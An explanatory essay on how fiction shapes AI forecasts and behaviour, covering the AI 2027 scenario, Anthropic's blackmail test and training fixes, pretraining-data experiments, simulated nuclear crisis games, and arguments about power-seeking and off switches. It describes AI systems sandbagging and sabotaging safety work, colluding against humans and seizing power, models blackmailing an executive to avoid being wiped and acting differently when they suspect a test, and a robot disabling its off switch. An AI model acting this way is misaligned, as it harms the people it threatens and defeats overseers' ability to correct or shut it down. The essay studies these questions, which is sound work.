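In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AIs that speed up AI research. Chinese spies steal one of them in February 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and has developed aims of its own. Agent-4 secretly sabotages safety work that might expose it. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some of this work, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing it badly on purpose. After a whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop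 using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. Politicians and generals come to depend on this successor, and in 2030 the AI that replaces it kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds AIs that people can understand better. Humans keep control, although a very small group controls the AIs.

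The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed more plausible. Lifland told Filan (2026), on a podcast about AI safety research, that they added the other ending partly to avoid seeming more certain than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but nothing they came up with seemed realistic. That is weak evidence that such endings are unlikely, because the team may just have failed to think of a realistic one.

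### The numbers beside the plot

Yudkowsky objected that an author can't write a probability distribution into a plot. The AI Futures Project tried to address this by publishing its forecasts separately. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story this happens in March 2027.

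| Forecaster | Median year | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three professional forecasters | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All three medians are later than the story's date. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that the story follows something like their mode, the most likely year. Suppose someone gives 2026 a 5 percent chance, 2027 a 15 percent chance, and every later year less than 15 percent. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event has an 80 percent chance of coming later. Many readers would not guess this from a title with 2027 in it, and in November 2025 the team added a note to prevent misunderstandings.

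According to Lifland, the date forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. They did not produce the plot. The story was also much harder to revise than a probability. Kokotajlo's median moved later before publication, but the dates in the story mostly stayed the same because shifting them by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting.

AI 2027 also gives fewer numbers for its events than for its dates, and it gives no probability for either ending. Lifland recalls that the team gave the particular goals they chose for the AIs perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance, and says any other specific choice would also have been unlikely.

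A story that chooses the most likely event at every step will have too few strange events. In Lifland's example, something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The best guess for any single month is that nothing strange happens, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one strange event is about 63 percent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few strange events, though including more would have made it easier to criticize.

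Yudkowsky's objection therefore still partly applies to *AI 2027*. The supplements describe how uncertain the team was about dates, but people who read only the story see a single sequence of events.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in 1983. They described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

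Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean a teller who was not a feminist, and people make fewer mistakes when asked how many women out of 100 fit each description. But Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters in 1982, when each person saw only one version of the question. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

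The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a cause. *AI 2027* has many such details, including a stolen model, a leaked memo and a narrow vote. Each helps explain what follows but makes the complete story less probable.

The 11 percent chance of a plot with ten steps, each 80 percent likely, holds only if the steps are independent, and in a forecast they rarely are. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each step is 95 percent likely, and an even chance that it is slow, in which case each is 65 percent likely. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to about 31 percent:

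0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.65^10 ≈ 0.31

Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this in one of their models. They listed several abilities an AI would need before it could replace programmers, and assumed that if one took a long time to develop, the others probably would too.

An ending can also be much more probable than any one story that leads to it. Lifland says the team considers human defeat "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs run everything, and that the biological weapons in the race ending are only one way it could happen. Finding those weapons implausible therefore doesn't refute the ending. To support it, the team needs a separate argument that most of the other paths also lead to human defeat, because making the story more vivid doesn't show that.

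### How the plot differs from a film's

Films about AI usually show an open revolt. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because an AI that seems loyal will be allowed to design its successor. In the race ending, that successor could attempt a coup in December 2027, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it gives good advice and trades political favours instead. Skynet would have needed the same patience in the two-period bargaining example.

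The concealment only partly succeeds, though. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of Agent-4's sabotage before the story splits, so the race ending depends on officials who see ambiguous evidence and decide to continue.

In 2028 the rival Chinese and OpenBrain AIs agree to support each other against humans. The following year their governments replace both with a jointly designed AI, which carries out a compromise between the two AIs' goals. The slowdown ending, where only the Chinese AI is misaligned, includes a similar deal. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government, and the American AI reports the offer to the White House. The resulting treaty gives the stronger American side most of the resources in space. To make it enforceable, both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only an AI bound by the treaty.

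Neither ending includes a long war between humans and machines. In the race ending, the AI silently spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities in mid-2030 and then triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, and this is the only part that resembles *The Terminator*. The United States and China also build huge arsenals and come close to war with each other.

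The AIs in AI 2027 follow game theory better than Skynet does, because they wait until resistance is hopeless and avoid fighting each other. But a strategically sensible plot can still be improbable, and AI 2027 was also meant to keep people reading.

### How it has fared

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story's first months with what happened.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
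|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of real time covered about eight months of the story. That figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent, but almost half of those concerned computing power. The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule but acknowledged that some of them were easy.

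In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used about 75 percent for his own extrapolation. Part of the increase may come from the team dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from its count, including the disappointing coding score. The team thought the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but the section on mid-2026 had not. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the story says, and the least accurate prediction was about how much the public would care about AI.

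The team has also changed its dates several times. In July 2025 they moved their model's median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August they moved their forecasts slightly earlier. They now forecast an "automated coder", a somewhat easier milestone at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the story's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 percent. All the new forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

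### What the grades can't show

The two endings of AI 2027 share the same events until the committee votes in October 2027. Correct predictions about revenue or coding before then fit both endings equally well, so they are not evidence about whether humans survive.

Benchmark scores may be weak evidence of when very capable AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about dates because one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of what AI can do in the real world. The story's claims about misalignment are even harder to grade, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* wrote that for now "'aligned' is a claim, not a measurement."

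### Criticisms and replies

The original forecast of dates depended heavily on how fast AI models' time horizons would grow. A model's time horizon, as measured by the AI testing organization METR, is the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland also gave a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. In that case, infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon would become infinite by the end of 2028, however short it was at the start.

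After feedback, Lifland revised this model in May 2025, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029. In the August 2026 update, the team acknowledges that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate, which can lead to very different predictions. The team now gives more weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and put the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

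Uplift is hard to measure, however. A METR study suggested a figure as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because his forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the team admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

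Uplift was also among the measures furthest behind the story. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025 because METR had not yet published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the low grade mostly reflects the correction to that starting estimate, rather than slow growth since. That explanation is reasonable, but the original forecast still overestimated how useful AI already was.

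*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that only one side in the race ending benefits from powerful AI. If technology has advanced far enough to design the biological weapons, people should also have much better defences against them. The story itself has cures for most diseases by 2029. Lifland would presumably answer that misaligned AIs are running the defences by then. So the disagreement is about whether people would still have any capable AI they could trust.

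The AI Futures Project has since explored a more competitive world in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind.

Another critic published his own forecast so that people could check it later. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Deciding who was right may be difficult, because the two sides could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether any of it was scary or counted as meaningful self-improvement.

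### Do scenarios help people forecast?

Armed forces have commissioned fiction for similar reasons. In 2005 the Canadian army published *Crisis in Zefra*, a story by the novelist Karl Schroeder about soldiers in a future African city. The US Marine Corps published a collection of stories in 2016, and the British defence ministry published one in 2023. France's defence ministry set up a "Red Team" of science-fiction writers in 2019. In one of its scenarios, people displaced by rising seas form a pirate nation and attack a space elevator in French Guiana. The ministry wanted to find threats that its planners had overlooked, and a story can help with that even if its events are very unlikely. No published experiment seems to have tested whether officers who read such stories make better forecasts.

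Researchers have tested related methods, with mixed results. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. They then gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent, because each outcome seemed more likely once they had imagined it in detail. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies. Volunteers who learned to use base rates and average several estimates made more accurate forecasts than those who learned to construct scenarios.

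Scenarios can still correct overconfidence. In experiments Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students who worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities.

The best result for methods like the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* comes from Kesten Green, who in 2002 compared ways of predicting decisions in six real conflicts. People using their own judgement were right 28 percent of the time, and game theorists 37 percent. When people acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64 percent of the time. This is encouraging for exercises about how governments and companies might behave. But Green's players were humans imitating other humans, and nobody knows how well a person can play an AI much more capable than any human.

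Planners can also use a scenario to look for ways to avoid it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), in July 2026 the team followed *AI 2027* with a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that the move to superintelligence would take many years instead of one.

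## Claude's blackmail test: AI models that learned from stories

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested how AI models behaved in a fictional office scenario. In the best-known version, a model managed a company's email under the name Alex, with the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that new managers with other priorities were about to wipe the model, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, was having an affair. Although nobody had told them to threaten anyone, many models warned Kyle that the affair would come out unless he cancelled the wipe. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96 percent of runs.

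Anthropic calls such behaviour "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful actions that models take in tests when something threatens their goals or continued operation. Agentic AI can act on its own, for example by sending emails, as well as answer questions.

The result resembles a scene from *2001*, and there are two ways to explain it. The model may have worked out that it could not serve its goal once it was gone, which is the argument from instrumental convergence. Or it may have learned from many stories that threatened machines fight back, and continued this story in the same way. The models' written reasoning cannot show which explanation is right. One model wrote that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to serve American interests. This is the instrumental convergence argument, but researchers have been publishing it since 2008, so the model could have picked it up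 from its training text.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic published its own explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers had considered three possibilities. The safety training, meant to make Claude behave well, might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Other training, such as teaching Claude to complete tasks, might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text.

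They now think a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, almost all its safety examples were ordinary conversations, and hardly any showed an AI using tools such as email. They think the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way its pretraining text suggested an AI in such a story would.

Part of the evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In another of Anthropic's invented scenarios, an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. This suggests that safety training had partly attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, but it doesn't show where the other characters' behaviour came from.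 Kutasov and colleagues measured the name effect only in the sabotage scenario, so its size in the blackmail test is unknown.

Other evidence comes from training a model on better stories. The researchers generated fiction in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories and then on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less in the tests than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

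Training on a much larger collection of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is lower than Claude Opus 4's 96 percent because this was an experimental model. Since the collection combined documents and stories, it's unclear from this result how much the stories contributed. There is better evidence from a separate comparison, in which adding about 12,000 stories about characters who set boundaries, cope with criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories described ordinary situations, such as an awkward talk with a user. But the model with the extra stories was also trained on more text overall, and Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would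 have worked.

They try to rule out the first two possibilities by pointing out that behaviour improved during later training. But that experiment used only training exercises meant to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether learning to complete difficult tasks could have had a bad side effect.

### Was it science fiction?

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. They added good stories, found an improvement, and inferred that bad stories had been part of the problem. They did not test this by removing science fiction from the pretraining text and running the blackmail scenario again. A remedy can work without undoing the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin.

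Their own results include a remedy that involves no stories about AI. They wrote conversations in which a human faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude is under no threat and has nothing to gain. Here is how training on these conversations compares with more direct methods, averaged over three scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

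| Extra training | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not giving in to a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to humans in ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger whose examples closely resembled the test. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, the rate went back up to 19 percent. So the quality of the reasoning in the training text seems to matter a great deal, whether or not the text is fiction.

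These experiments are good evidence that the safety training had a gap. The claim about science fiction is a plausible guess, because pretraining text also includes thrillers, reports of real corporate scandals, and essays by AI researchers predicting that a threatened AI would resist. A model could have learned to blackmail someone over an affair from text about humans doing it.

### Changing what a model reads

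Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that models behave badly because their training text describes AIs behaving badly. The name comes from a March 2025 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. To test this, researchers need to change the text about AI and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

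The default model learned from ordinary web text. For a second model, the team removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned menacing non-human minds such as HAL, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. A third model learned from the ordinary text plus computer-written documents in which AIs make the wrong choice in high-stakes situations, and a fourth learned from the ordinary text plus documents in which AIs make the right choice. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the total and included mock research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

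The team then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Another AI model had written the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. For 2,671 questions, the added documents covered similar situations, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each question. The team held out the other 1,503, writing no documents for them, to see whether any effect would spread to new situations.

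Finally, all four models went through the same further training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after this training. In the "after" columns, the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
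|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm. It made fewer misaligned choices than the default model on both sets of questions, and a smaller difference remained after further training. Good examples helped far more than filtering did. Their effect also carried over to the held-out questions, although both sets came from the same field, so training on one gave some preparation for the other. Average scores on seven tests of general ability were only slightly lower, by at most 4 percentage points.

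### Results that cut the other way

The bad examples give the hypothesis much less support. They raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the held-out ones. After further training, the model that had seen them made fewer misaligned choices than the default on both sets (21 percent against 34, and 15 against 31). It should have been the worst of the four models if reading about bad AIs simply made models bad.

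Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on with plenty of examples of bad behaviour may be easier to correct, because later training then has a definite behaviour to counter. They cite other research in which models trained on some toxic text were easier to make safe. This would also explain why filtering helped less than adding examples. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, whereas the filtered training data contained very little about such choices.

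Timing also mattered. When the team added bad examples only in the last 1 percent of training, misaligned choices rose to about 73 percent on matched questions and 68 percent on held-out ones. Further training lowered these rates only to 43 and 38 percent, still worse than the default. In these experiments, then, bad examples did lasting harm when they came late in training. Films and novels are scattered throughout a model's pretraining text, which is closer to the case where the harm was small and temporary.

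The smaller differences are also less certain. Training a model cost about $35,000, so the team could not afford to train each version several times. The reported margins of error come from asking the questions in eight different formats, and they don't measure how much two models trained on the same kind of text would differ. A drop from 45 to 9 percent is almost certainly real, but a rise from 45 to 51 percent might not be.

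Tice and colleagues also did not isolate fiction, because their filter removed news, research and novels together. They tried adding only stories about good AIs, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, but these helped far less than the targeted documents. They think this is because most of a novel describes scenery and characters other than the AI, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about deceiving its developers.

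This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's success with stories. Anthropic's models were larger, and its stories centred on the AI and narrated its reasons. Those differences may explain the disagreement, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

Both teams found that examples of AI behaving well helped, so developers have reason to add such text. The results give little reason to ask novelists to write kinder AI characters or safety researchers to publish fewer warnings. On the matched questions, removing all discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points, while keeping that discussion and adding 1 percent of good examples lowered them by 36 points.

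### Do models replay the Cold War?

Nuclear war is another subject that models learn about mostly from imagined accounts, because almost everything people have written about two nuclear powers fighting is theory, planning or fiction. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) remarks that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war. There are no records of one, but models have been trained on many books about how one might go.

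*AI Arms and Influence* found that language models seldom backed down after nuclear threats. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games against one another. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power, loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were adapted from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, an American Cold War strategist.

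At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. The models also wrote like Cold War strategists, discussing credibility, thresholds and rungs on the escalation ladder. Gemini invoked Thomas Schelling's "rationality of irrationality", the idea that a leader can gain by seeming a little mad.

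Payne thinks the models' willingness to use tactical weapons may come from strategic writing that treats such weapons as usable. He also considers other explanations, including that models lack the fear that held leaders back in 1962. He rejects the stronger objection that the models were merely matching patterns from the Cold War. All three models faced the same scenarios and played both sides, yet each had a distinct style. If they had been following Cold War patterns, he argues, they would have managed crises carefully and stopped short of nuclear use, as real leaders did.

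That last argument confuses what Cold War leaders did with what strategists wrote. Leaders never used nuclear weapons after 1945, but many rungs of Kahn's ladder involve using them. A model that imitated the books would therefore use nuclear weapons much more often than the leaders did, and the models did. Their different styles show that the books can't be the whole explanation, since companies also train their models differently after pretraining.

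The design of the games could also have caused much of the escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more extreme action, and a side with a large enough lead won. A player who had never heard of Kahn could have learned to escalate from the results of the first few turns. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to bravado, and Gemini used almost the same words to explain its erratic play. It may have been acting out that description, although Payne found that the models' styles persisted whichever side they played.

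The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes a rule that sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The rule did this 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The post objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as the models' own behaviour. The objection is fair for the most extreme outcomes, and accidents could have raised the other totals too, but they can't explain why no model ever chose to concede anything.

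The 95 percent figure spread quickly and became less precise as it did. Payne uses it both for games in which each side made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, and for games in which at least one side used a tactical weapon. King's College London applied it to signals and threats in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), while AI Frontiers wrote that models had reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. Panda and Reddie (2026) mention the alarming headlines in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, whose title adapts one of HAL's lines. AI Frontiers suggests that the study attracted so much attention because it fits a film plot that goes back to 1957. If so, Bostrom's good-story bias affects which experiments people hear about, as well as which futures they imagine.

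AI Frontiers also argues that no government will let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Political leaders would not give up such a decision, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep it. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is handing missile silos to a chatbot, but that models already advise human strategists. It is therefore worth finding out whether their advice repeats old books on strategy. The games can't show this, because every model in them was presumably trained on the same kind of literature. Researchers would need to use the approach of Tice and colleagues and compare a model trained on those books with one that wasn't.

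### Imitation without the motive

The training experiments show another way for stories to affect what happens, but they don't make films about robot uprisings evidence that one is coming. If developers filled the training text with stories about loyal AIs and their models became more loyal, the stories would have partly come true, even if their writers knew nothing about AI. Predicting a model's behaviour from fiction therefore depends on how much of it the model was trained on, at what stage, and what training came afterwards, rather than on how well the writer understood machines.

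A language model can learn a plot from stories without acquiring the characters' motives. If it writes a threatening email, it could be continuing a familiar kind of story, much as it would complete a limerick, with no fear of being switched off and no lasting wish to survive.

An AI that planned to survive would behave differently from one that imitated a drama. In the bargaining examples, a system that expects to grow stronger does best by staying quiet and being useful. The blackmailing models instead acted like film villains, threatening a man who could have reported them and writing out their reasons where researchers could read them. In one version of the 2025 test, the replacement model would have pursued the same goal, so the models didn't need blackmail to protect that goal, but some still used it. This fits imitation better than careful planning, though a poor planner might make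 the same mistake.

The distinction also affects what people should do, because offers, threats and legal rights might influence an AI that wants to survive, whereas an AI that is only continuing a story needs different training. It would make no difference to Kyle, who would receive the email either way. And a model that imitates a cunning character well enough will have to produce cunning plans.

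Good behaviour can be imitation too. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what the model itself believed. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still showed this gap. Kutasov and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character it has learned to play, so another prompt might still bring out a different character.

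### How far an invented test generalizes

Anthropic invented the company, the affair and the planned wipe, but the model's responses were real. Anthropic could choose the prompt, run the model many times and count the results, which is impossible with a fictional AI such as Skynet. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon recommend putting people into simulations of future technology, and this test used the same method with a language model as the participant. The count is direct evidence of how the model responds to that prompt, but its behavior in a real office would depend on several other factors.

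A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In a variant of the 2025 blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in about 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. So an obviously artificial scenario may make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers could not control which conclusion the model reached, and whatever led it to that conclusion may also have affected whether it blackmailed.

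Even if the model was continuing a story, the same behavior could do harm in real use. A real inbox could also contain an affair, a deadline and a plan to replace the AI, and a model might treat that as the start of a drama too. Such inboxes are rare. But if one working session in a million put a model in a comparable position, and it blackmailed someone in 96 percent of those, a billion sessions a year would produce about 960 blackmail attempts. The 96 percent comes from a test, but nobody has measured the one in a million, and the estimate depends equally on both. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are more direct evidence of what models do outside invented scenarios.

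Small changes to a scenario can also greatly change how a model behaves. GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious to a tester who saw only Payne's games without a deadline, where it reached tactical nuclear use only 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use in every game and won 75 percent of its matches.

A good result can mislead in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. In situations unlike those, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on broader methods. Opus 4.5 scored zero for misbehaviour on the blackmail test and similar ones, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this does not rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has thought to test.

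Later models may also have been trained on accounts of the test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so none of them could recognize it. Developers of newer models can't assume this, because the story of Kyle and the AI that threatened him is now widespread online. A newer model that declines to blackmail him may have learned better values, or it may only have learned the expected response to this scenario.

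## The 2026 agent break-ins and the objection that AI risk is science fiction

People who worry about AI often hear that they have watched too many films. This can be a fair complaint about where a worry came from, but it doesn't show that the worry is mistaken. Rejecting a claim because it resembles a film plot is also an error, the reverse of generalizing from fictional evidence.

Suppose you give an AI uprising odds of 1 to 9. You meet an engineer who expects one and treat that opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. If you later learn that the opinion comes entirely from *The Terminator*, it stops being evidence, and the odds return to 1 to 9. They should not fall any lower, because the engineer is uninformed rather than reliably wrong.

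Resemblance to a film could count slightly against a forecast if false forecasts resemble films more often than true ones do. This is plausible, since film-makers choose plots for their drama, but fiction also depicted submarines, Moon landings and video calls before they became real. If 90 percent of false forecasts about technology resemble some film and 60 percent of true ones do, the resemblance multiplies a forecast's odds by two-thirds. That lowers a probability of 10 percent to about 7 percent, which is too small a change to justify dismissing the forecast.

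People make the same mistake with the word "magic". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls arguments in which sceptics granted that AI might become powerful if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then got it in ordinary ways. Calling a forecast magic or science fiction lets a critic avoid saying which step is impossible.

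### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun did better than this in 2019. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which they wrote together, complains about films but also gives an argument that doesn't depend on them:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
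2. Humans associate intelligence with dominance because, among our primate ancestors, clever individuals rose in the group and had more offspring.
3. The instinct to survive comes from natural selection.
4. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve such an instinct.
5. An AI will therefore serve whatever goals people set for it, and will not want to take over.

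They support the second premise with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They still expect AI to cause harm through new weapons, lost jobs and inequality, and they think fear of the Terminator distracts people from these dangers.

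Most people who fear AI accept the first premise, and the paperclip maximizer thought experiment depends on it. The fourth premise is true but incomplete, because developers also select by repeatedly adjusting a model towards whatever behaviour scores best, and language models learn from text written by people who did evolve. Although no model had evolved, some models in Anthropic's blackmail test threatened an executive to avoid being replaced.

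The largest gap is between the fourth premise and the conclusion. Birds evolved the ability to fly, but aeroplanes fly without having evolved. The premises show that an AI need not seek power, but to show that it won't, Zador and LeCun would also have to rule out every way of acquiring the tendency besides evolution.

### Seeking power without an instinct for it

One such way is instrumental convergence. In his 2008 version of that argument, Steve Omohundro wrote that even a chess-playing robot, if built without special precautions, would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, all to win more games. Bostrom's list of such instrumental goals also includes keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology.

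Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Suppose success is worth 1, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.95, while disabling it first, at a 1 percent risk of spoiling the errand, has an expected value of 0.99. A robot that maximizes expected value will therefore disable the switch. It does this without any fear of death, and it has no reason to object to being switched off once the coffee has arrived.

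LeCun and Russell argued about this example online in 2019. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without building in safeguards. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.04 for touching the switch would protect it. Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible*, published the same year, that this answer is inadequate because a rule forbids only the tricks its author thought of. A sufficiently intelligent machine with a reason to get round the rule will probably find another trick. For example, it might lock the door to the room instead of touching the switch.

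Russell would rather make the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −2 to its owner, and only the owner knows which.

| Robot's choice | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan regardless | −0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 0.5 |

A robot that cares about its owner's interests does best by letting the owner control its off switch. It loses this reason to defer if it becomes certain that it knows better, or if the owner often judges badly.

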